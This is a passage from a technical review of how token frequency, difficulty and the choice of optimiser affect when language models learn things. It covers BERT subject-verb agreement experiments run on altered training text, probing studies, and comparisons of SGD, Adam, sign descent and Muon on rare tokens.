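Experiments with artificial data come closer to separating frequency from difficulty. A small model learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23, grouped into ten levels by length. It learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last. All ten levels were equally common in training, so this order seems to reflect difficulty.

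Even though each level appears equally often, individual expressions don't. If the shortest expressions contain one operation (addition, subtraction or multiplication) on two numbers from 0 to 22, there are only 1,587 of them. Each would appear about 3,200 times among the 51.2 million training examples, whereas almost every long expression would be new. The model could have memorised the shortest expressions, so the order among the longer levels, where memorising is impractical, is the clearest evidence of difficulty.

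The researchers then made the shortest expressions about a hundred times as common as the longest. Among the examples the model learned in both versions, the order of learning stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.87. This is a fairly easy test, because the new mix favoured the expressions the model already learned first. A mix that favoured long expressions would show whether frequency can overturn the order.

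The last experiments varied when the extra exposures came. The researchers resumed training at three different points and moved 10 percentage points of the data from expressions that the model had learned early to a group with a particular learning time. When the model was about to learn that group, it reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. When the group was far from the model's current stage, the extra exposures made little difference and occasionally hurt. In a related test, the researchers replaced the correct answers with random wrong ones in examples that the original model never learned, which made up 5% of the training data. Validation loss hardly changed over the next 10,000 steps, which suggests that the model had been learning almost nothing from the correct answers.

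These results are direct evidence that exposures are not equally useful. In this task, an exposure helped far more when the model was close to learning the example than long before. A model may therefore learn a difficult token late partly because many of its exposures to that token came too early to help.

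## Subject-verb agreement: retraining with altered word frequencies

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of word frequency directly instead of relying on regression. They trained BERT from scratch many times on copies of the same text, altered to change how often 60 verbs appeared. They then measured errors in subject-verb agreement, the rule that makes "the dog runs" correct and "the dog run" wrong. BERT made more errors when a verb form became rarer, and also when the verb's other form became more common.

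### Three hypotheses

Wei and colleagues compared BERT with three idealised systems. An ideal rule user has the correct number, singular or plural, for every noun and verb, and always matches the verb to its subject. A memoriser of word pairs tracks which nouns and verbs occur together but does not represent number. The third system applies the rule correctly but has noisy information about each word's number, so it sometimes treats a singular word as plural or the reverse.

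| System | Noun-verb pairs absent from training | Effect of word frequency | Source of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal rule user | No errors | None | None |
| Memoriser of word pairs | Near chance | Strong | Too little data on the pair |
| Rule user with noisy knowledge of words | Few errors | Rare words cause errors | Misjudging the number of the subject or verb |

The first two are theoretical extremes. The table leaves out possibilities between them, such as a model that has no explicit rule but treats each noun like other nouns that appear in similar contexts.

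### Natural and nonsense sentences

In each test, BERT reads a sentence with a blank in place of the verb and assigns a probability to both the singular and plural forms of the verb. It passes if the correct form gets the higher probability, so random guessing gives an error rate of 50%. Each form is a single token, so the model can't use the "-s" in "adds" and has to learn from context that "adds" is singular.

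The natural test has 23,298 sentences from Wikipedia. Many contain other clues to the right verb form, such as the word "two" before the subject. BERT's training text, about 2.3 billion tokens, also came from Wikipedia, so it may have included some of the test sentences.

For the nonsense test, the researchers combined 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames, in singular and plural, to make about 7.5 million sentences. One example is "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect." They chose the frames from 600 candidates, rejecting 381 because something besides the subject revealed its number. The other nouns in a frame stay the same whether the subject is singular or plural. In the example, "providers" is always plural, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would be right only half the time.

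### Errors on seen and unseen pairs

Wei and colleagues first tested a BERT model trained on the unaltered text. They counted a noun-verb pair as seen if both words appeared together in at least one training sentence. The table compares BERT's error rates with those of two simple memorising baselines.

| Method | Natural, seen | Natural, unseen | Nonsense, seen | Nonsense, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
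| Choose the more common verb form | 39.1% | 39.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Choose the form that occurred more often with the subject | 22.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| BERT | 3.3% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 17.6% |

A model that had only memorised pairs would have to guess on unseen ones, and BERT did far better than guessing. Overlap between the natural test and the training text can't explain this, because any pair from a training sentence would count as seen. BERT had therefore learned something that applies across words, although this could be similarity between words rather than an explicit rule.

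Frequency still had a large effect. On nonsense sentences, the error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as its rival, and 62.5% when the rival was at least 16 times as common. The second rate is worse than guessing, so BERT must have favoured the common form, beyond any lack of knowledge about the rare one. The most extreme case was "long", which occurs 490 times as often as "longs". BERT made almost no errors when "long" was correct, but chose wrongly 98.5% of the time when "longs" was correct.

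These results can't show whether the model does poorly on "longs" because the word is rare or because its rival is common. Across all the verb forms, absolute frequency and frequency relative to the rival correlated at about 0.6, so forms with common rivals also tended to be rare.

BERT might also get some verbs wrong because they are ambiguous, whatever their frequency. Among the five worst forms, "long" is usually an adjective, and "fishes", "rounds" and "combats" are singular as verbs but plural as nouns.

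### Changing absolute frequency

To separate these causes, Wei and colleagues chose 60 verbs, such as "emphasize", "threaten" and "announce", whose singular and plural forms each occurred at least 10,000 times. Few of these verbs are also common as nouns, which largely removes ambiguity. The researchers deleted every sentence containing these verbs and put back only as many as each experiment required.

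In the first experiment, both forms of every verb occurred equally often. The researchers trained a new model at each of nine frequencies, from 1 to 10,000 occurrences per form. The table gives the error rates on nonsense sentences.

| Occurrences of each form | Error on seen pairs | Error on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 50.1% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 48.9% |
| 10 | 43.7% | 45.1% |
| 30 | 29.6% | 30.8% |
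| 100 | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| 300 | 22.1% | 22.8% |
| 1,000 | 20.4% | 20.0% |
| 3,000 | 16.3% | 16.9% |
| 10,000 | 15.4% | 14.5% |

Rarity alone therefore causes errors. The models performed at chance on verbs they had seen once or three times. Most of the improvement came between 3 and 100 occurrences, and a hundredfold increase beyond that lowered the error rate by only about nine points.

Differences in overall quality can't explain the trend. The amount of training text varied by less than 1%, and the models predicted hidden words in general about equally well. Their accuracy was 59.91% when the 60 verbs occurred once and 59.96% when they occurred 10,000 times.

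The table also compares seen and unseen pairs better than the first test did. In ordinary text, unseen pairs tend to contain rarer verbs, which could explain some of the extra errors on them. Here, all verbs in a row have the same frequency. From 10 occurrences upwards, the two error rates never differ by more than three points, and at 10,000 the unseen pairs do slightly better. Having seen a particular pair in training evidently helped BERT little once it had learned the verb. The 63.4% in the first row is much less reliable than the other figures because it covers only 672 test sentences (12 word pairs in 56 frames).

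Wei and colleagues conclude that BERT needs roughly 10 to 100 examples to learn whether a verb form is singular or plural, although a single sentence could in principle reveal it. These examples are distinct sentences, and the models probably trained on each one many times. Training lasted 4 million updates, which would cover the whole text once if each update used only 575 tokens, and BERT's usual batches contain tens of thousands.

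### Changing relative frequency

In the second experiment, the researchers held one form of each verb at either 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. They varied the singular form for 30 verbs and the plural form for the other 30, so that the results would not depend on which form was more common.

When the rival became more common, errors on the fixed form increased. The fixed form occurred just as often as before, so relative frequency has an effect of its own. Errors on the rival decreased, but this is less informative, because its absolute frequency had risen too.

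A preference for the more common form is also one of the first things language models learn about verbs. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) tracked agreement through the training of Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds per size. At first, the models nearly always preferred "is" to "are", so their accuracy was high on singular subjects and low on plural ones. For other verbs, they preferred the more common plural form, such as "admire" over "admires".

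Between about steps 128 and 512, the models began to match the verb to the nearest noun. Accuracy improved on simple sentences with the less common form, but fell on sentences in which the more common form was correct and the nearest noun differed in number from the subject. After that, accuracy rose in every condition. The average over all conditions hid most of these changes, and changed little until somewhere between steps 256 and 512.

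Michaelov and Arnett did not alter the training text, so their study can't show that frequency caused the early preference. But one would expect this preference from models that learn word frequencies before they learn to use context, and Wei and colleagues' second experiment shows that its effects can last until the end of training.

### Tracing the errors with probes

If BERT is a rule user with noisy knowledge of words, it should choose the wrong verb form only when it misjudges the number of the subject or the verb. To test this, Wei and colleagues trained two probes, small classifiers that try to recover a piece of information from a model's internal states:

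- The subject probe reads the internal state at the blank and predicts whether the sentence needs a singular or plural verb.
- The verb probe reads the internal state of a visible verb, in a sentence with a blank in place of the subject, and predicts whether that verb is singular or plural.

The researchers trained the verb probe on other verbs and tested it on the 60 whose frequencies they had changed.

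In the absolute-frequency experiment, the subject probe was about equally accurate at every verb frequency, while the verb probe made more errors on rarer verbs. The two probes' combined error rate was close to BERT's. This supports the third hypothesis. BERT may produce "the dog run" because it has wrongly classified "run" as singular, even if it applies the agreement rule correctly.

In the relative-frequency experiment, BERT made more errors on the fixed form as the rival became more common, often choosing the rival instead. Yet the verb probe could still recover the correct form's number from BERT's internal states about as well as before. Wei and colleagues regard this as closer to the behaviour of a memoriser. They leave open whether the preference for the common form overrides the rule or whether BERT has no rule to apply in these cases.

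A model that follows the rule could also behave this way if it were slightly uncertain about the subject. Suppose "announce" is 100 times as common as "announces", and a model gives a 95% probability that the subject is singular. Weighting each form by its frequency gives 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for "announces" and 0.05 × 100 = 5 for "announce", so the model favors the wrong form by about five to one. If the forms were equally common, it would favor the right one by 19 to one. The subject probe would count the model as correct in both cases, because the model gives the correct answer about the subject the higher probability. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it predicts that a more common competing form should lower accuracy most in sentences where the subject is hard to identify.

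### What probes cannot show

A probe can recover information that the model itself never uses. To find out whether BERT uses what it stores about number, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, removed it:

1. They trained a linear classifier to predict number from BERT's internal vectors.
2. They deleted the direction in those vectors that the classifier relied on.
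3. They repeated this until no linear classifier could recover number.
4. They measured how much worse BERT had become at agreement.

Deleting number information damaged agreement when it was removed from the subject in the first eight layers or from the blank, where the verb goes, in the last few layers, but not in other layers. This suggests that the information moves from the subject to the blank before the last few layers. BERT also stores number differently for nouns and verbs. Deleting the directions that encode number for verbs had little effect when applied to a noun, so the damage from the other deletions was not just a result of disturbing the model.

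This is good evidence that BERT uses number information for agreement, as Wei and colleagues' interpretation requires. But Lasri and colleagues studied an ordinary BERT model, so their results don't show that the retrained models used the information the verb probe recovered when a competing verb form was much more common.

A model may also store information before it uses it well. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to predict from the internal states of Pythia-410M whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The probe improved fastest at about step 300, while the model's accuracy on agreement tests improved fastest at about step 1,400. The real delay may be shorter, because a baseline that used only the last word before the verb was already 84.7% accurate, and the probe needed about 1,000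 steps of training to beat it. The probe and the agreement tests also used different sentences.

A probe's failure is hard to interpret too. Wei and colleagues trained the verb probe on verbs with their natural frequencies, then applied it to verbs that might have occurred only once. If BERT stores number differently for very rare verbs, the probe could miss information that is there. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) acknowledges a similar limit in its method, which can show that BERT uses a piece of information but can't prove that BERT doesn't use it.

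### Why noun frequency seemed not to matter

An earlier paper, *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It tested hundreds of nouns in BERT, GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, using six sentence templates for subject-verb agreement and four for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". Each noun's score was the average margin by which a model preferred the grammatical version of a sentence. Noun frequency varied by a factor of more than 10,000 but explained at most 0.1% of the variation in scores.

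Nouns that did well in one model tended to do well in another, with significant positive correlations in 24 of 30 comparisons, so the scores were not just noise. Yu and colleagues also added an invented noun, "wug", to BERT and GPT-2 and trained them on five sentences containing it. With some kinds of sentence, the models then handled "wug" about as well as real nouns. This makes it harder to explain why they handled some common nouns poorly.

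Wei and colleagues also found no effect of noun frequency in their own nonsense sentences, so the difference between the studies is mainly between nouns and verbs. In an agreement test, the model is given the noun and has to choose the verb. It doesn't choose between the noun's singular and plural forms, so a more common form can't displace the correct one. A noun's number is also often clear from the word before it, such as "a" or "these", while the model usually has to infer a verb's number from its subject.

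The range of frequencies matters as well. All 200 of Wei and colleagues' nouns occurred at least 100 times, and Yu and colleagues describe a range of about 100 to a million occurrences. For verbs, most of the improvement came before 100 occurrences, so neither study would have shown a similar effect for very rare nouns. The difference in range can't be the whole explanation, though, because errors on verbs continued to fall after 100 occurrences.

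Frequency range may also help explain why recent models cope well with rare words. When White and Arase replaced common words with very rare ones, the median change in accuracy on tests of word forms, including agreement, was +0.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell most on tests that depended on information about a particular word, such as whether a verb can be passive or a noun refers to a man or a woman.

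Their rarest words occur at least 16 times per billion words of ordinary text. A trillion words of training text would contain such a word about 16,000 times, more than the highest frequency in Wei and colleagues' experiments. A word can therefore be rare in the language but still appear often enough in the training data for a model to learn its grammatical number. The test also kept word frequency similar within each sentence pair and did not vary the ratio between competing forms, so it doesn't contradict the finding on relative frequency.

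### Other experiments with controlled training text

*Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (Leong and Linzen, 2024) applied the same approach to passive sentences. English speakers accept "the cup was dropped by a boy" but not "one hour was lasted by the meeting". In the 100-million-word training text, "drop" occurred about three times as often in active sentences as in passive ones, and "last" about 181 times as often. Leong and Linzen cut the passive uses of "drop" from 1,146 to 18, so that its ratio of active to passive uses matched that of "last". They did the same for 12 pairs of verbs and trained five models on each altered text.

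In every case, the models' preference for the active sentence over the passive one grew, while their judgements of other verbs did not change significantly. But the altered verbs matched the verbs they imitated only when the imitated verb was "resemble", which the models accept in the passive more readily than the others. The ratio of active to passive sentences is therefore one cause among several. This experiment doesn't separate relative from absolute frequency, since removing passive sentences changes both.

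In another experiment, Leong and Linzen avoided this problem by adding an invented verb that never occurred in the passive and varying the number of active uses from zero to 2,000. The preference for active sentences grew as the verb became more common. However, sentences containing the verb generally became more probable, so the preference probably grew because active sentences gained more probability than passive ones, rather than because the models learned to reject the passive.

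Word frequency can also distort comparisons between training texts. In one standard agreement test, the verb form in "the pilot smiles" occurs 180 times in a collection of speech to children but only 19 times in a Wikipedia sample of the same size. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) therefore built test sentences from words that occur in both texts, including common and rare words from each. Training on speech to children did not produce better agreement than training on Wikipedia, contrary to some earlier claims.

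The frequency of word pairs can matter even when individual verbs are equally common. In *Collocational bootstrapping*, Hobbs and McCoy (2026) trained small Transformers on artificial sentences with 40 nouns and 40 verbs. They kept all the verb forms equally common but varied how strongly each verb favoured particular subjects. The probability of a verb's r-th most common subject was proportional to 1/r^α, so a larger α made the subject more predictable. They also withheld ten nouns from each verb to test the models on new pairs.

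Within each training sentence, the nouns were either all singular or all plural, so the models could fit the data perfectly by matching the verb either to its subject or to the nearest noun. Hobbs and McCoy then tested the models on sentences in which the other nouns differed in number from the subject.

| Predictability of the subject | New pairs, all nouns alike in number | Familiar pairs, other nouns differ | New pairs, other nouns differ |
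|---|---|---|---|
| Low (α near 0) | High accuracy | Poor | Poor |
| Moderate (α about 1.4) | High accuracy | High accuracy | Nearly perfect |
| High (α near 3) | Lower accuracy | High accuracy | Poor |

When the subject was hard to predict, the models could handle withheld subject-verb pairs without having learned the right rule. When it was too predictable, they tied verbs to particular subjects and did worse on withheld pairs. Success on these pairs is therefore evidence against memorising, but it doesn't show which rule the model has learned.

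Wei and colleagues' nonsense sentences distinguish the two rules, since matching the verb to the nearest noun would give a 50% error rate. BERT's error rate was between 13% and 22% on frames with one to four distracting phrases, so its verb choice usually agreed with the subject.

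## Rare tokens and the choice of optimiser

The optimiser partly determines how much a token's rarity slows learning. Kunstner and colleagues found that gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, learned common tokens but made almost no progress on rare ones. Adam, the standard choice for language models, made progress on both. The optimiser therefore affects how to interpret a plot of accuracy against exposure count, the simplest control for frequency.

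### Gradient descent and Adam

The gradient g of a parameter is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves each parameter w against its gradient:

new w = w − α × g

All parameters share the step size α. Full-batch gradient descent calculates the gradient g from the whole dataset, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random batch, which takes much less computation.

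Adam also takes account of how large each parameter's gradients have recently been. It keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient:

new w = w − α × m / (√v + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If a parameter's gradient has been steady at 0.001, m and √v are both 0.001 and the parameter moves by about α, the same as if the gradient had been steady at 10. Sign descent is a simplified version of Adam that ignores the size of the gradient and moves every parameter up or down by α.

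A rare token contributes little to the average loss, so the parameters that matter only for that token have small gradients. Gradient descent therefore changes them slowly, while Adam largely corrects for the difference in gradient size.

### Loss curves by frequency group

Kunstner and colleagues used each optimiser to train GPT-2 Small on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tuned the step size separately for each. They sorted the vocabulary by frequency and split it into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. If the roughly 50,000 tokens followed Zipf's law exactly, the first group would contain one or two tokens and the last about 34,000. The overall loss curve is the average of the ten groups' curves, so poor predictions in the rarest group raise it as much as poor predictions in the most common group.

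Adam reduced the loss in every group, while SGD reduced it in the common groups but hardly improved it in the rare ones. After 15,000 steps of SGD, the loss on the rarest group was still higher than before training, although the model had processed about 790 million tokens from that group, counting repeats. The curves for held-out text showed the same difference between the optimisers, so Adam's gains on rare tokens were not just memorisation.

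Grouping words by frequency can also reveal declines in performance that an average hides. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), enlarging the vocabulary of an 85-million-parameter model lowered the loss on the 2,500 most common words but raised it on the rarest 20,000. The overall loss still fell because common words dominate it.

### Isolating frequency

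Rare tokens in real text may be hard to learn for reasons other than rarity. Kunstner and colleagues therefore built datasets in which rare classes were otherwise no harder to learn than common ones.

One experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images in each of ten classes, and added 10,240 new classes of five images each, made by copying digits and drawing a small barcode in the corner. The new classes made up about half the data. Gradient descent fitted the original classes but made almost no progress on the new ones, while Adam improved on both. When trained on the barcoded images alone, with every class equally common, gradient descent reached negligible error within 200 steps, so the barcodes themselves did not cause the failure.

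The researchers also took two samples of about 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. One had ten images in each of 1,000 classes. The other followed Zipf's law, with about 1,300/k images in the k-th class. SGD and Adam performed similarly on the balanced sample, but SGD fell behind Adam on the Zipf sample, mainly on the rare classes.

A third test trained a linear model on random inputs with unrelated labels. No class was inherently easier than another, yet gradient descent again fit the rare classes more slowly.

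The gap on rare classes under SGD remained with full-batch training, in which every step uses every example, so it does not arise only because random batches miss those classes. Giving rare classes more weight by multiplying each class's loss by 1/√π, where π is the class's frequency, improved SGD's results on all four problems tested. The stronger weight of 1/π helped on two problems and hurt on the other two, probably because it changes the training objective too much.

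Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, removed parts of a small Transformer one at a time until it could learn only how often each token occurs. SGD still lagged behind sign descent in this final model, which uses no context, so context can't explain the gap.

Imbalance does not always slow gradient descent. Kunstner and colleagues found that it had little effect in the linear model when the inputs were nearly orthogonal, meaning that they had almost no direction in common. An update that fits one example then barely changes the predictions for the others, so the model learns examples of common and rare classes at about the same speed. In Transformers, the internal vectors for different tokens tend to point in partly similar directions, so language models are closer to the case in which imbalance slows training.

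### A toy calculation

Kunstner and colleagues explain the gap with a deliberately oversimplified model. Each class has one parameter w, with a best value of zero and a loss of ½w². The total loss weights each class by its frequency π, so the gradient for w is πw. Each step of gradient descent with step size α multiplies w by 1 − απ, so after t steps the remaining error is (1 − απ)^t times the original.

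With α = 10, a class with π = 0.1 reaches zero error in one step. For a class with π = 0.0001, each step multiplies the error by 0.999, so halving it takes ln 0.5 / ln 0.999, or about 693 steps. A larger step size would speed up the rare class, but above α = 20 the common class would overshoot so far that its error would grow at every step.

Sign descent uses only the sign of πw, so π has no effect on the update. Every class moves towards zero at the same rate, although with a fixed step size it may then oscillate around zero.

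In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) studied a more realistic case, a model that predicts each word from the one before. Under Zipf's law, the number of steps that gradient descent needs to reach a low error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size, while the number that sign descent needs grows only with the square root of vocabulary size. When frequencies fall off more steeply than Zipf's law, gradient descent no longer slows down as the vocabulary grows, and sign descent scales worse. The advantage of sign-like methods therefore depends on the long tail of rare words in language.

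### Reading exposure plots

The toy model implies that the right way to adjust a learning curve for frequency depends on the optimiser. This is an inference, not an experimental result. The table assumes that each step covers 10,000 tokens, that gradient descent uses α = 10, and that each sign-descent step removes 1% of the starting error.

| Token frequency | Gradient descent: steps to halve error | Gradient descent: exposures | Sign descent: steps to halve error | Sign descent: exposures |
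|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 69 | 690 | 50 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 693 | 693 | 50 | 50 |

Under gradient descent, the two tokens need almost the same number of exposures, so their error curves align when plotted against exposure count. Under sign descent, the curves align when plotted against training steps, and plotting them against exposures instead makes the rarer token look ten times quicker to learn, even though the two are equally hard. An exposure plot could therefore hide a real difficulty with a rare token or exaggerate the difficulty of a common one. The same risk applies to frequency-adjusted curves for the chirality marks, since those models were trained with Adam.

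Adam only approximates sign descent. *Ember* (2026) explains that dividing by the root mean square of the gradient, as Adam does, makes updates roughly independent of frequency if the gradient and its root mean square both shrink in proportion to frequency. The root mean square doesn't shrink in proportion when many batches lack the token. Suppose a parameter has a gradient of 1 when its token appears and 0 otherwise. If the token appears in one batch out of four, the average gradient is 0.25 and the root mean square is 0.5, so the average update is about half of α. If it appears in one batch out of 400, the figures are 0.0025 and 0.05, and the average update is about a twentieth of α. A hundredfold drop in frequency therefore cuts the update only tenfold. By this rough calculation, rare tokens would still look slow to learn when accuracy is plotted against steps, and quick to learn when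 it is plotted against exposures.

### Muon and rare facts

Muon, a newer optimiser, works on whole matrices of parameters. The gradient of a matrix can be written as a sum of patterns, G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the u's and v's are vectors and each s is the strength of its pattern. Muon sets every strength to 1 before updating the matrix. Facts that occur often tend to produce strong patterns, so equalising the strengths gives rare facts more influence. Adam evens out the updates to individual parameters, which may not even out how quickly the model learns facts that share those parameters.

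Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, tested this with invented biographies. A 160-million-parameter model learned to answer questions about 32,768 people, such as where they were born or worked. The most common person had 196,608 training examples, while the rarest 16,384 people had six each. The researchers measured accuracy on the first token of each answer. The table's relative exposures are the number of examples multiplied by the training step, scaled so that the last row is 1.

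| Examples per person | Step | Relative exposures | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2,000 | 3.2 | 15.6% | 31.2% | 85.4% |
| 96 | 5,000 | 8 | 31.4% | 93.6% | 99.6% |
| 24 | 5,000 | 2 | 14.8% | 29.8% | 96.4% |
| 24 | 10,000 | 4 | 29.4% | 89.0% | 100% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 1 | 12.6% | 26.4% | 97.6% |

At step 10,000, accuracy on the rarest people was 97.6% with Muon, 26.4% with Adam and 12.6% with SGD. The biographies were randomly generated, so their content gives no reason for the rare people to be harder to learn about. However, the test measures recall of training data, not how well the model handles rare words in new contexts.

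These figures are a rough check on the inference about exposure plots. With Adam, the model had seen people with 24 examples only 25% more often by step 10,000 than it had seen people with 96 examples by step 2,000. Yet accuracy was 89.0% for the rarer group and 31.2% for the more common one, so an exposure plot would make the rarer people look much quicker to learn.

But the same comparison for SGD gives 29.4% and 15.6%, so exposure counts probably don't align its curves either. With all three optimisers, a group a quarter as common reached about the same accuracy in twice as many steps, and therefore with half as many exposures. The invented words in *The Strawberry Problem* came close to this square-root pattern. It probably arises because a real network shares parameters between people, whereas the toy model has separate parameters for each class. By step 10,000, the model has trained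 more on the questions and the form of the answers, so it may learn more from each new exposure. Three checkpoints are too few to establish the exact relationship.

Comparing tokens of similar frequency within one training run avoids this problem. These tokens have had similar numbers of exposures at every step, so any difference between their curves is about the same whether accuracy is plotted against steps or exposures.

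Muon's benefit came mainly from the parts of the network thought to store facts. When Wang and colleagues applied it only to the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that determine what information is passed on, accuracy on the rarest people was 95.4%. When they applied it only to the matrices that determine where attention goes, accuracy was 28.6%, close to Adam's.

Muon's advantage over Adam depends on the task. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) repeated the barcoded-digit experiment and found that Muon and Adam both fitted the rare classes, while gradient descent did not.

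Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, studied the internal representations of tokens instead of accuracy. They widened the feed-forward layers and measured how many dimensions the representations effectively used. For the rarest tokens, which made up a third of the text, doubling the width multiplied the number of dimensions used by about 1.4 with the Adam variant AdamW and by about 2 with Muon (calculated from their fitted exponents). The AdamW fit was fairly loose, and using more dimensions doesn't necessarily mean predicting rare tokens better.

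### Batch size

SGD's poor results in the GPT-2 experiment may be partly due to its large batches. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens with several batch sizes. Well-tuned SGD with momentum, which carries over part of each previous update, performed about as well as Adam with the smallest batches but fell behind as batch size increased. The largest batch had 524,288 tokens, the same as in the GPT-2 experiment. With small batches and long training, SGD beat Adam on a model with a billion parameters.

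Srećković and colleagues argue that class imbalance doesn't directly explain these results. The toy model partly explains them, since halving the error on a rare class takes 693 steps however many tokens each step covers. Smaller batches provide more steps from the same text, which helps as long as the step size can stay the same. This doesn't explain why Adam benefits less from the extra steps, but it suggests that a token may need fewer exposures in a run with smaller batches, which is another reason to be careful with exposure counts.

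### When Adam underestimates rare tokens

Small batches can also cause a lasting error with Adam. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyses the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. When a rare token appears, its score gets a large upward gradient, which immediately raises v, so Adam shrinks the upward update. While the token is absent, its score gets small downward gradients and v gradually falls, so Adam shrinks these updates less and less. The token's predicted probability can therefore settle below its true frequency, and in Kar's main theoretical case a smaller step size doesn't change where it settles.

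The size of the error depends on how quickly Adam forgets old gradients, which a setting called β₂ controls. Kar measures rarity relative to this memory as

κ = (1 − β₂) / (qB)

where q is the token's frequency and B the number of tokens in a batch. The error becomes large when κ is above 1, meaning that the token typically stays away for longer than Adam's memory lasts.

Kar tested this on a small language model with artificial data and batches of 256 tokens. With β₂ = 0.95, Adam gave rare tokens on average only about 7% of the probability that their frequency warranted. With β₂ = 0.999, the figure was about 94%. For SGD it was about 80%, a shortfall that Kar attributes to unfinished training, since SGD has no such bias in theory. A rare token's surprisal could therefore level off too high because of the optimiser, even if the token is easy to predict. Retraining with a higher β₂ would help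 show whether the optimiser is the cause or the token is hard to predict.

This should affect very few tokens in large-scale pre-training. With two million tokens per batch and β₂ = 0.95, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 40 million. With 4,096 tokens per batch, the threshold is about one in 80,000, and most tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary that followed Zipf's law would be rarer than that.
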